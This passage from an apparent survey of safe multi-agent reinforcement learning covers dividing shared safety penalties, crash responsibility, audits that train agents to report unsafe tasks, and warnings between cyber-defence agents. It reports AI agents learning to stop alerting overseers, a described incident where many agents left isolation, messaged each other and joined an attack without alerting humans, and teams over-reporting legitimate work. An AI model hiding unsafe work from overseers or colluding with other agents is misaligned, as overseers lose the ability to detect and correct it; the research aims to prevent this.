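MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives all agents the same penalty, tripled the share of episodes without a violation but more than halved the share that reached the goal. Safe success was no higher than with no penalty. MAPPO-Lagrangian also used separate networks for the robots and penalised violations at every step, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the cost. The equal-shares row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same cost and a shared network. Those teams mostly avoided the obstacle but almost never delivered the payload, much as the deadlock example predicts. Updating the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its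 step sizes, raised their safe success to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL.

SafeDiSTL's advantage shrank as the task got harder. With two obstacles, its safe success rate was 16.2%, against 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, the rates were 3.5% and 2.2%, a small difference given that SafeDiSTL's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. SafeDiSTL also avoided violations in fewer episodes there, 17.4% against 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

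### Results in navigation and traffic

In the navigation task, four agents pass through two gaps between obstacles while staying close enough to keep their communication network connected. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 43.9%, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. SafeDiSTL did better than MAPPO-Lagrangian because it reached the goal more often, in 71.9% of episodes compared with 53.0%. The two methods kept the agents connected about equally often.

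Equal shares failed differently here. With the running-maximum cost, 54.3% of episodes reached the goal but only 2.6% stayed connected throughout. With a cost at every step, 90.4% stayed connected but only 12.6% reached the goal. Switching the multiplier to Adam in the latter case lowered the share that stayed connected to 12.0% and raised the share that reached the goal to 61.3%. Part of the apparent benefit of dividing the cost may therefore come from how well each multiplier rule happened to suit the task.

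The traffic task gives the clearest evidence that division isn't always needed. Six agents control how quickly vehicles enter a shared central region, which must not hold more than about 8,786 vehicles. Both columns are relative to MAPPO:

| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety cost | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
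| Equal shares, running-maximum cost | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |

Vehicles completed far more trips under SafeDiSTL than under the two established methods, but they completed even more when the violation was split equally, with almost as little time above the limit. The gain over MAPPO-Lagrangian here probably comes from the running-maximum cost or the shared network. Each vehicle adds equally to traffic in the centre, wherever it came from, so an equal split may already be close to right.

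### What sensitivity misses

To calculate sensitivities exactly, SafeDiSTL needs a simulator that can supply derivatives, which is difficult when objects collide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivities instead by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. In the payload task, three robots each choose two force components at each of 500 steps, so one episode could require up to 3,000 further simulations, although most could start partway through. Many security violations, such as obeying a malicious instruction, either happen or don't, so they have no suitable margin to differentiate.

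Sensitivity also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. Suppose robot A pushes the payload towards an obstacle with a force of 3, while robot B pushes it away with a force of 1. A small change in either force moves the payload by the same amount, so both robots have the same sensitivity and receive the same penalty, even though B made the collision less severe. In this case, splitting the penalty by sensitivity has no advantage over an ordinary shared penalty.

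In other cases, dividing the shared cost among agents can introduce error. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their update is a biased estimate of the update for the shared cost. More data averages out the noise from an equal penalty but may not remove this bias. In the payload task with one obstacle, accepting the bias to reduce the noise was clearly worthwhile.

### Influence and fault

An agent can strongly influence a violation without being at fault, because it may have had no safer option. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure each vehicle's responsibility for a crash after it happens. For each step before the crash, they suppose that some of the vehicles switch to the safest available action while the rest repeat what they did. From the next step on, every vehicle acts as safely as possible. They calculate the probability of a crash for every possible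 group of switching vehicles, use the Shapley value to divide the differences among the vehicles, and scale the shares to add up to 1.

They tested the measure on three simulated crashes based on types in US road safety records:

| Crash | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian while another car drives alongside | First car 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle, with another vehicle nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, other vehicle 0 |
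| A car leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | Car 1, truck 0 |

The truck is assigned 0 responsibility because the model gave it no alternative to driving on in its lane. A sensitivity measure could assign it a large share, since a slight change in its speed would have changed the gap. If the model had let the truck brake in time, either driver could have prevented the crash alone, and the method would probably have split responsibility equally, as it did for the U-turn. That split is debatable, because traffic rules commonly require a driver making a U-turn to give way. Niu and colleagues note that their measure leaves out law and convention.

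The calculation took between 1.6 and 88 seconds per crash with only two or three vehicles, which is acceptable for an investigation but slow for training on thousands of episodes. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a related idea in training, for simulated cars merging onto a motorway among human drivers. For each action a car could take, a learned model generates eight possible futures, and the average cost of the two worst is that action's risk. The car's responsibility is the amount by which the risk of its chosen action exceeds the average risk under a safer version of its policy. The safer version multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−risk) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

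Suppose a car is equally likely to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, with risks of 5, 2 and 1. The safer policy mostly brakes and has an average risk of 1.3. The car is responsible for the difference of 3.7 when it accelerates, and for nothing when it brakes. If all three actions had a risk of 5, the car would be in as much danger as it was when accelerating, but it would be responsible for none of it because no action would be safer. Training then requires larger reductions in risk from cars with more responsibility, within the limits of what one policy update can achieve.

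Teng and colleagues also trained a version that assigned every car the same responsibility. In the densest traffic, with three training seeds, successful merges fell from 31.0% to 13.0% and average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second, while crashes rose slightly from 4.7% to 6.7%. Equal responsibility mainly made the cars slower, which fits the payload results. In medium traffic, the success rates were almost the same, at 50.7% and 49.7%, but the cars with equal responsibility were again much slower.

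Avoidable risk is a better guide than raw influence, but it depends on what an agent could have known. In the request example, suppose the reader recognises a malicious request but says nothing, and the executor carries it out. Niu and colleagues' method would assign all the responsibility to the executor, because skipping the request was the safest action and the method assumes that agents see the full state. The reader would get none, because the method also assumes that the executor will act safely with or without a warning.

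To give the reader a share, the calculation has to predict how the real executor would have responded to a warning. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) traces such effects by using Shapley values to divide the effect of one action among the agents whose later actions pass it on. The reader's silence caused the violation if a warning would have made the executor skip the request. An executor that ignores warnings would have carried out the request anyway, so a counterfactual penalty gives the reader no reason to warn it.

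## When a shared reward discourages reporting unsafe work

A designer can divide a penalty among agents only after noticing the violation. If nobody outside the team has noticed unsafe work, the designer may learn of it only from an agent that saw it, but a shared reward can train agents not to report. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 1 when the team completes a task, whether or not the task is safe. An agent that stops an unsafe task by reporting it lowers every agent's reward by 1, including its own. Training then makes reports less likely, even if the agents never agree to hide anything.

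Agents can also stay silent about unsafe work for other reasons. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR found no agent that tried to alert a human in the transcripts it reviewed. Those agents had separate tasks and no team reward. A team reward would have added a direct incentive to stay silent.

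*Avalon-M1* describes a related decline in reporting among teams of language models that share one network and one reward. In a simulated cyberattack, at least one agent alerted human overseers in 77% of runs after 50 training steps, in 20% after 100 steps, and in at most 3% from step 150 on. Agents still refused to join the attack, and in nearly every run until step 180 they considered in their reasoning whether to raise the alarm. Reporting also fell to almost zero in a scenario about taking control from humans. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, it fell from 68% to below 40% and then recovered. The paper suggests that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but its experiments do not isolate the cause.

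### The reporting game

Casheekar and Tangirala study the incentive in a simple game. Each task e has a benefit b_e and a set of witnesses, the agents that can stop it by reporting. Each agent chooses once whether to report or stay silent, and that choice applies to every task it witnesses. A task is completed only if all its witnesses stay silent, so a single report stops it, whereas a warning would inform a teammate but leave the task running.

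To counter the reward for silence, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. Agent i faces an audit with probability aᵢ and a fine of Fᵢ. It may also have a base cost cᵢ, which covers any cost of silence that doesn't come from audits. The expected cost of its silence is called its deterrence:

dᵢ = cᵢ + Fᵢaᵢ

Let sᵢ be 1 if agent i stays silent and 0 if it reports. When all the tasks are unsafe, the expected team reward is

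Σ b_e × (product of sᵢ over the witnesses of e) − Σ dᵢsᵢ

where the first sum runs over tasks and the second over agents. The fines come out of the team reward, so every agent shares them. An audited agent that stayed silent incurs its fine even if another witness stopped the task.

### Why a shared policy can stay silent

Suppose every task has k witnesses and all agents share one policy, which stays silent with probability p. If the agents draw their actions independently, a task is completed with probability p^k. With total benefit B and total deterrence D, the expected reward becomes

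J(p) = Bp^k − Dp

Full reporting earns J(0) = 0 and full silence earns J(1) = B − D, so full reporting is best whenever D is greater than B. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, the values are:

| Probability of silence p | Benefit p⁴ | Cost 1.5p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

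The reward is lowest at about 0.72. Gradient training moves p in whichever direction raises the reward, so a team that starts at 0.9 moves towards full silence, although full reporting would earn more. The turning point is where the slope, kBp^(k−1) − D, equals zero:

p* = (D / kB)^(1/(k−1)) = 0.375^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

A single task with four witnesses shows why. If each witness has a deterrence of 0.375, one report saves the team 0.375, but the team also loses the task unless another witness has already stopped it. If each witness stays silent with probability p, the other three all stay silent with probability p³, which is 0.73 at p = 0.9, so on average the report loses the team more than it saves. Once one witness reports reliably, reports from the other three lose nothing and save 0.375 each. The witnesses, like the robots at the doorway, would gain by changing together but not by changing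 one at a time.

The gradient for the shared policy adds up the effects of each agent changing alone, so near full silence it counts the loss of the task four times, although four simultaneous reports would lose it only once. Full reporting is the best policy once D exceeds B, but full silence remains a local optimum until D reaches kB. The designer may therefore need up to k times as much deterrence to get a silent team to change, which in the example means 4 instead of 1. Extra witnesses add chances to stop an unsafe task once agents report, but they also make silence harder to unlearn.

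Critics of parameter sharing usually object that it can fail when agents need to act differently. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, in an extreme case, full sharing can be exponentially worse than the best joint policy. Here all agents should report unsafe work, and one network can easily represent that policy. The difficulty is getting the agents to learn it when none of them report yet.

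### Separate policies and the elimination condition

Now suppose each of the four witnesses has its own policy and the total deterrence is still 1.5. If the auditor spreads it evenly, a team near full silence stays silent, because a witness that reports avoids a loss of 0.375 but gives up nearly 1 in reward. If one witness instead has a deterrence of 1.2 and the others have 0.1 each, the first learns to report regardless of what the others do, because silence can never earn it more than 1. Once it does, the task is never completed, so silence earns the others nothing and a deterrence of 0.1 is enough to make them report too.

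Casheekar and Tangirala extend this argument to any division of the agents into groups, where each group shares one policy. Their elimination condition works like this:

1. Find a group whose total deterrence exceeds the most that its silence could still earn.
2. Remove that group, together with every task its members witness.
3. Recalculate what silence could earn the remaining groups, and repeat.

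In symbols, the procedure removes group g from the remaining set S if

D_g > L_g(S) = Σ m_eg b_e

D_g is group g's total deterrence, and m_eg is the number of task e's witnesses in group g. The sum covers only tasks whose witnesses all belong to groups still in S.

If the procedure removes every group, training with exact gradients reaches full reporting from any starting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If some groups remain, and each has less deterrence than the reward its silence could bring, a team that starts close enough to full silence keeps completing the tasks that only those groups witness.

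Some kinds of reward sharing have larger drawbacks than others. In a small example, agents A and B witness one task, agents B and C witness another, and each task has a benefit of 1.

| Agents that share a policy | Total deterrence must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and C | 2 |
| A and B | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

A and C can share a policy without increasing what the auditor has to cover, because they have no task in common. If A and B share a policy, the auditor has to cover the benefit of their common task twice.

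### A common draw or a different fine

The factor of k also depends on the agents drawing their actions independently. If all agents act on the same random draw, they either all report or all stay silent. A task is then completed with probability p instead of p^k, and the expected reward is

J(p) = (B − D)p

Whenever D exceeds B, this falls steadily as p rises, so training moves towards reporting from any starting point. The drawback is that the team acts as a unit, so when some tasks are unsafe and others are legitimate, it either stops them all or completes them all.

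Another remedy is to fine the team only when an unsafe task is completed. In the four-witness example, the same total fine of 1.5 then gives

J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p⁴ = −0.5p⁴

which also falls as p rises. This is the ordinary shared penalty of earlier sections, with λ = 1.5 per completed unsafe task. Casheekar and Tangirala work through the two-witness version with a single task and no base costs, and note that the remedy may not carry over to more complicated games. It also gives up something useful. Once one witness reports reliably, the others avoid the fine whether they report or not, so the team may come to depend on a single reporter. A fine for silence gives every audited witness a reason to report.

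### Training silent teams to report

The experiments used 24 simulated teams, each with 64 agents, 128 tasks and either four or eight witnesses per task. Every team faced eight recurring situations, four in which all tasks were unsafe and four in which all tasks were legitimate and audits carried no fines. The legitimate tasks meant that a team couldn't succeed by reporting everything. In each of two runs per team, Casheekar and Tangirala first trained one network without audits until each agent reported about once in 80,000 decisions. They then introduced audits and continued training with PPO. A run succeeded if the agents completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

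The main comparison was between assigning the witnesses of each task to different networks and shuffling the agents among groups of the same sizes. All the arrangements below had the same audit budget and, except where noted in the table, used audits designed for separated witnesses.

| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, independent draws | 99.99% | 0 |
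| One network, common draw | below 0.01% | 48 |
| Witnesses in separate networks | 51.20% | 9 |
| Same, with equal audits for all agents | 99.95% | 0 |
| Shuffled groups | 84.79% | 0 |
| Shuffled groups, audits redesigned for them | 77.23% | 0 |
| One network per agent | 71.33% | 0 |

Separating witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with shuffled groups (95% interval 21.03 to 45.13). The interval accounts for variation between teams, but not for the large variation between training runs. Eight of the nine successful runs also used the same type of team, in which the witnesses to a task were neighbours in a ring.

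Part of the advantage came from the choice of audits. The advantage fell to 26.03 points when the shuffled groups had audits designed for them. It fell to 4.78 points when both arrangements also had twice the budget, with an interval of −3.98 to 13.55, so there may have been no difference. Doubling the budget with the original audits left an advantage of 18.91 points. Separating witnesses therefore seems most useful when audits are scarce.

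Giving every agent its own network didn't solve the problem because the audits were suited to groups that shared a network. They concentrated on the agents in each group that were cheapest to audit and left at least 40 of the 64 agents unaudited. When a group shared a network, its unaudited agents could learn from fines on the others, but an unaudited agent with its own network was deterred only by its base cost.

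The common draw succeeded in every run, as the formula predicts. It also restricted the team's exploration to two joint actions and changed the scale of PPO's updates, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the success.

### Why meeting the condition was not enough

Audits satisfied the elimination condition for separated witnesses on all 24 teams, yet most runs failed. The theorem assumes exact gradients, while PPO learns from sampled episodes. At the start of training, a typical network had an 82% chance of producing a batch with no reports in unsafe situations, which would give no direct evidence about the value of reporting. On a subset of teams, training four times as long reduced unsafe completions under separated witnesses from 42.44% to 26.97% and raised successes from 8 to 14 out of 24.

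Starting with more frequent reports also helped, but only for some arrangements. On a larger set of teams, Casheekar and Tangirala reset the networks so that each agent reported 5% of the time. Separated witnesses then succeeded in 32 of 72 runs, up from 19. The single shared network returned to almost complete silence in all 72 runs. This was expected, because 95% silence was above its turning point in every unsafe situation.

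When agents started by reporting 25% of the time, many teams learned to report legitimate work too. With eight witnesses per task, teams ended up completing less than 90% of legitimate tasks in at least 31 of 36 runs for every arrangement tested. If other witnesses are likely to stop a legitimate task anyway, an agent that stays silent incurs its base cost and gains nothing. Large fixed penalties can cause much the same overcaution.

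A second study tested where to place audits by comparing several allocations of the same audit budget on 24 new teams with separated witnesses. With audits based on the elimination condition, teams still completed 57.41% of unsafe tasks. With an allocation that made silence as unprofitable as possible for every coalition (any set of agents that might stay silent while the rest report), they completed 99.62%. The difference was 42.22 percentage points (interval 38.23 to 46.13), although both allocations made full reporting the best policy. With four times the budget, the two performed about equally well. An auditor with limited resources should therefore check which agent or group would learn to report first, as well as whether reporting is optimal.

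All of these games last one step, and the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and never misjudges an agent. Mistaken fines could discourage legitimate work. In the second study, the expected fines for full silence added up to B, while legitimate work brought in between 0.65B and B and had base costs of 0.5B. If the auditor also checked legitimate work at the same rate, wrongly fining silent agents in 15% to 50% of those audits, depending on the situation, would be enough to make reporting everything more profitable than working. When the auditor had the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, unsafe completions under separated witnesses rose from 51.20% to 66.45%.

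### When sharing spreads the desired behaviour

A shared network can also help, if some agents receive a strong enough signal to behave well. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams in which only some agents had a shield. Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

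π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

If an agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two actions, and their probabilities of being safe are 0.9 and 0.1, the shielded agent chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. Training also penalises unsafe policies, so the shield influences the network as well as the action taken.

In one experiment, five agents each decided whether to pay into a common pot, which was multiplied by a random factor and divided equally among them. The shield made an agent always contribute, and Chatterji and Acar varied the number of shielded agents from none to five. With the same number of shielded agents, teams that shared both policy and critic networks contributed at least as much as teams that shared only the critic or nothing. This held even when the average factor was 0.5, so that contributing lost money. Through the shared network,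 agents without shields also learned to contribute, against their own interest.

They found a similar effect in a grid world where agents can gather plants alone or hunt a stag together for a larger reward. When two of the five agents were shielded, teams that fully shared rewards cooperated much more than the others. Without any shields, fully sharing teams did worst, with almost no cooperation and very low rewards. Sharing seems to amplify whatever behaviour the combined training signal favours, whether or not the designer wants it.

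"Safe" in these games means following a rule such as cooperating, which isn't always the cautious choice. Agents that hunt a stag alone incur a penalty, and the fully shared teams incurred the most penalties. The evidence is also limited to five training runs per setting in small games. Still, partial shielding worked better here than Melcer and colleagues' warning suggests, perhaps because of the extra training term.

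Splitting up a shared network can also make cooperation worse. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, each for its own reward. When all the agents shared one network, cooperation declined as they explored more. Dividing them at random into ten groups, each with its own network, made the decline smaller, but the grouped agents cooperated far less to begin with.

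The reporting game suggests a way to use partial shielding. If a shield forced one witness to report each unsafe task, the other witnesses would gain nothing by staying silent, and even a small fine would push them towards reporting. The shield would have to recognise unsafe tasks, or it would stop legitimate work too. Neither Casheekar and Tangirala nor Chatterji and Acar tested this combination.

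## What agents learn when they share threat assessments

A warning, unlike a report in the game just described, lets a teammate avoid the dangerous part of the work and carry on with the rest. The team's gain depends on how accurate the warnings are and on the penalty weight.

### The value of a warning

Until now, the executor in the request example has known nothing about individual requests. Suppose the reader flags the ones it finds suspicious. Of every 100 requests, 10 are malicious, and the reader flags 9 of those. It also flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Half of the 18 flagged requests are then malicious, compared with only 1 of the 82 unflagged ones. As before, the threshold for λ is 1 divided by the malicious share, now worked out for each group:

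| Requests | Share of all requests | Chance of being malicious | Worth executing when λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request, without warnings | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Flagged | 18% | 50% | 2 |
| Unflagged | 82% | 1.2% | 82 |

When λ is between 2 and 82, the team does best by executing only the unflagged requests. It then completes 82% of all requests, and 1% of all requests cause a violation. Below λ = 2, the executor should execute flagged requests too, so the warnings change nothing. Above λ = 82, it should execute no requests.

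The table below gives the best penalised score per request.

| λ | Without warnings | With warnings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain is largest at λ = 10, the threshold without warnings.

Warnings also help when the executor has a violation budget. If violations may occur on 5% of requests, the executor can accept every unflagged request, which uses one percentage point of the budget. Half of the flagged requests are malicious, so the remaining four points let it accept flagged requests amounting to 8% of the total. Completion rises to 90%, compared with 50% when all requests look alike.

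The team also becomes less sensitive to the choice of λ. At λ = 15, the team without warnings switches from executing nothing to executing everything when attackers cut the share of malicious requests to 5%. With warnings, the team executes only unflagged requests both before and after that change, and its violation rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

### Learning to send and use warnings

These figures are for a reader that already flags well and an executor that responds to its flags. At the start of training, flags carry no information. If the reader flags at random, the executor has no reason to treat flagged requests differently, and as long as it treats all requests alike, the reader's choices don't affect the reward. The pair can therefore get stuck in this state, much like the two robots at the doorway.

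If the penalty weight λ is above 10, an executor that can't yet use the flags learns to skip every request, and then even perfect flags make no difference. A designer could start with a weight between 2 and 10, so that the executor keeps working while the flags acquire meaning, or could train the reader separately on labelled requests.

Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained agents with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). During training, each message is a real number that enters the receiving agent's network. The algorithm traces the receiver's error back through that number into the sender's network and adjusts the sender directly, instead of relying on useful messages to occur by chance. After training, the agents round each message to a single bit.

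### How Co2PO decides when to warn

*Co2PO*, a method from February 2026, instead teaches each agent to predict its own violations and makes it send a warning when the predicted risk is high. At each step:

1. From its own observation, each agent computes a short summary of its state, a vector representing what it intends to do, a number between 0 and 1 for whether it will yield, and the probability p that it will soon incur a safety cost.
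2. If p is above a threshold τ, the agent writes all four to a shared board.
3. Each agent compares its own state summary with those its teammates have just written, and reads the three most similar entries.
4. It chooses an action based on its own observation and those entries.

The hazard predictor learns from labels that the algorithm constructs from recorded episodes. A step is a hazard for an agent if the agent's cost at that step exceeds 0.1. The agent's label at step t is 1 if any step from t to t + H is a hazard for it, and 0 otherwise. With a look-ahead of H = 3 and a single hazard at step 10, the labels at steps 7 to 10 are 1 and the rest are 0. The agent therefore learns to warn its teammates while they still have time to respond.

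The threshold adjusts itself so that agents write about 5% of the time:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (recent write rate − 0.05)

The threshold starts at 0.10 and stays between 0.05 and 0.95. A fixed target keeps the board from filling up, but it also means that the number of warnings doesn't reflect the amount of danger. When hazards are rare, the threshold can drop until agents write about risks of little more than 5%, most of which never occur. It rises when hazards are common, so agents write only about the most likely ones.

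The policy trains with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The training loss also includes half the hazard predictor's error and a penalty of 0.001 times the write rate. At the target write rate, this penalty is only 0.00005, so the threshold probably limits writing far more than the penalty does.

This design avoids much of the incentive problem in the reporting game. Each agent decides whether to write using a prediction that is checked against recorded costs during training, so a shared reward is unlikely to teach the agent to stay silent. However, the designer needs a cost signal for each agent at every step, which a simulator can supply but a real network often can't.

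### What the board contributed

The clearest evidence comes from two tasks in which several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot and must make it move fast within a safety budget. Two agents control HalfCheetah, a running robot, and four control Ant, a four-legged one. The figures are feasible returns, defined here as the best average return at any checkpoint whose average safety cost was within budget.

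| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No shared board | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Every agent writes at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training of the hazard predictor | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the board, feasible return fell by 7% on both robots, to almost exactly the level of MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the board seems to account for the whole advantage over that method. This ablation is more informative than comparing the two complete methods, because *Co2PO* also trained its policies with a learning rate more than five times MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

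Agents that wrote to the board at every step did no better than agents without a board on HalfCheetah, and did worse on Ant. Each agent reads only three entries, so routine entries from teammates in similar states can displace an entry from a teammate in danger. Ant has only four agents, however, so each can read entries from all three teammates. The extra entries must have done harm there in some other way, perhaps by making real warnings harder to distinguish.

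Removing the predictor's training raised the final cost most on Ant, from 11.3 to 28.2, which exceeded the budget. The agents still had a board and a threshold, but the number that triggered a message was no longer trained to predict actual danger. On HalfCheetah, the final cost rose from 15.2 to 23.1 but stayed within budget.

### Higher returns and more violations

Averaged over four tasks of this kind, *Co2PO* had a feasible return of 1,709 and MAPPO-Lagrangian one of 1,593, but the method with warnings was the less safe of the two:

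| Four speed tasks, budget of 25 | Co2PO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final cost | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| Highest cost at any checkpoint, by task | 126 to 154 | 3 to 4 |
| Test episodes over budget, by task | 29% to 45% | 0% |
| Training steps before first meeting the budget | 1.6 to 2.8 million | 16,000 |

A separate summary gives the paper's method an even higher mean peak of 231. The share of episodes over budget seems to cover all of training, because plain MAPPO went over budget in only 71% of episodes on a task where its final cost was 667. If so, the finished policies would be safer than the 29% to 45% suggests. But training lasted 3 million steps, and on one task the team met its budget only in the last 200,000.

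Both sets of final policies were within budget on average, with MAPPO-Lagrangian using about 6% of its budget and *Co2PO* about half. Part of *Co2PO*'s extra return may come from violations that the budget permitted, and a MAPPO-Lagrangian team tuned to use more of its budget might have closed some of the gap.

Looking ahead reduced violations, but not steadily as H increased. The mean final cost was 19.3 with H = 0, 12.3 with H = 3, 16.3 with H = 5 and 9.4 with H = 8. The published settings list H = 8, but the main results match the run with H = 3. Each setting used three training seeds, so some of this variation may be noise.

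The method also failed to keep agents safe on two harder navigation tasks, in which simulated ants have to reach several goals among hazards. Every method exceeded the safety budget in every test episode. The final safety costs with warnings were 78.8 and 71.3, compared with 56.3 and 76.3 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. An agent that predicts a hazard still has to know how to avoid it, and its teammates have to know how to help.

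### Warnings between network defenders

Agents have a more obvious need for warnings in network defence, where each usually sees only its own part of the network. Contractor and colleagues placed one defender in each part of a simulated network. The team loses 0.1 reward when the attacker takes over a user's machine and 10 when it takes over the main server. The team also loses reward for unnecessary countermeasures, so returns are negative and closer to zero is better. The researchers compared defenders that exchange one-bit messages with QMIX defenders, which send no messages but train with information about the whole network.

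| Test | One-bit messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% detection | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detection | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| Same, and messages unlock the analysis action | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| Same, and agents may block traffic | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Same, with ordinary users on the network | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network, with analysis and blocking | −26.4 | −43.4 |

Messages gave no clear advantage in the simplest games. Results improved once a message allowed its recipient to analyse a machine, which an agent could otherwise do only after detecting a threat itself. A warning is of little use to an agent that has no suitable response. Allowing more bits per message didn't improve the results. The comparison with QMIX may favour the communicating agents, because QMIX defenders presumably couldn't unlock the analysis action in this way. The two teams also used different learning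 methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of the messages alone.

*Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a team of defenders that includes a firewall agent, which can block traffic but observes only which parts of the network are already blocked. Like the executor, it can act on a threat but can't see one. Episode logs show a teammate detecting a scan and alerting the firewall agent, which then blocked the affected part of the network. In a larger test with one defender per machine, some agents analysed and restored their machines purely because of what teammates had observed.

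The agents in that study learned both what to send and who should receive it. With identical defenders, they reached a good policy nearly four times as fast as DIAL, and their average training reward was −6.5, compared with −7.9 for DIAL. But training became unstable with one defender per machine, and Popa and colleagues had to raise the penalty for unnecessary analysis and reduce the penalty for well-coordinated blocking. The logs show that warnings affected the agents' actions, but the researchers didn't run the same agents with messages switched off, so they couldn't measure how much the warnings protected the network.

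### Why 8-bit warnings helped only a little

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, using the simulated network-defence environment CAGE 4. Five defenders protect seven zones of a network, and each can broadcast eight bits per step. When a machine connected to a decoy (a fake service that no honest user needs), the defender broadcast that machine's location, using three bits for the zone and four for the machine. If the machine was in a teammate's zone, the teammate added a sign of compromise to its own observations.

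In the standard environment, these warnings would rarely have mattered. Attackers mostly scan the zones they already occupy, so a defender seldom catches a machine from a teammate's zone. For the test, Singh and colleagues therefore had attackers that knew of another zone do half of their scanning outside their own, and had defenders spend 90% of their actions setting up decoys.

Even then, the reward improved only slightly. Attackers could enter through phishing emails, which involve no scan for a decoy to detect, and some of their scans were stealthy. Ordinary monitoring also produced false alarms, so a teammate could be busy with uncompromised machines when an accurate warning arrived.

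Better local information helped far more in the standard environment. Keeping a record of past alerts raised reward by 12%, adding evidence of malicious files raised it by a further 42%, and decoy alerts raised it by another 11%. A designer with a limited budget may do better to improve what each defender observes directly, and to add warnings where attacks often cross between defenders' areas.

### Language-model defenders

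Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used the same eight bits for a summary that both language models and trained networks could read:

- Five bits indicate which defenders' zones malicious activity has come from.
- Two bits give the level of compromise in the sender's own zone: none, a scan or remote attack, control of a user account, or control of an administrator account.
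- One bit indicates that the sender is busy with an action.

Researchers placed one language model, o3-mini, in a team with four trained agents and examined the reasons it gave for its actions. When teammates signalled a possible compromise, it removed suspicious processes or blocked traffic. If they signalled that only a user account was compromised, it preferred to analyse machines or set up decoys, which disrupt users less. It had not been trained to respond this way, and its prompt explained only the message format and the available actions.

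The model also made mistakes with the messages, such as attributing a warning from agent 3 to agent 4. The sender indicates where the threat is, so after such a mistake the model may search a healthy zone while the attacker continues in another.

A team of only GPT-4o-mini agents had a mean reward of −2,547 across several kinds of attacker, compared with −493 for the trained team. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, it did worse than having no defenders. These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because the models are old, Castro and colleagues deliberately withheld the reward function from them, and each test had only two episodes. There was also no run without messages, so the value of the warnings is unknown.

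### False alarms

In the request example, a cautious reader can greatly reduce the number of requests the team completes. A team with λ = 20 completes only the requests that the reader leaves unflagged. If the reader flags half of the harmless requests instead of a tenth, the share completed falls from 82% to 46%, while the violation rate stays at 1%. If the reader flags everything, the team completes no requests and commits no violations.

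As attacks become rarer, a larger share of flags are false. If only 1% of requests are malicious and the reader is as accurate as before, 11 of every 12 flags are false. The executor should still skip flagged requests whenever λ is above 12. If it always skips them, it gets no further evidence about them, so it can't learn that the reader has become too cautious.

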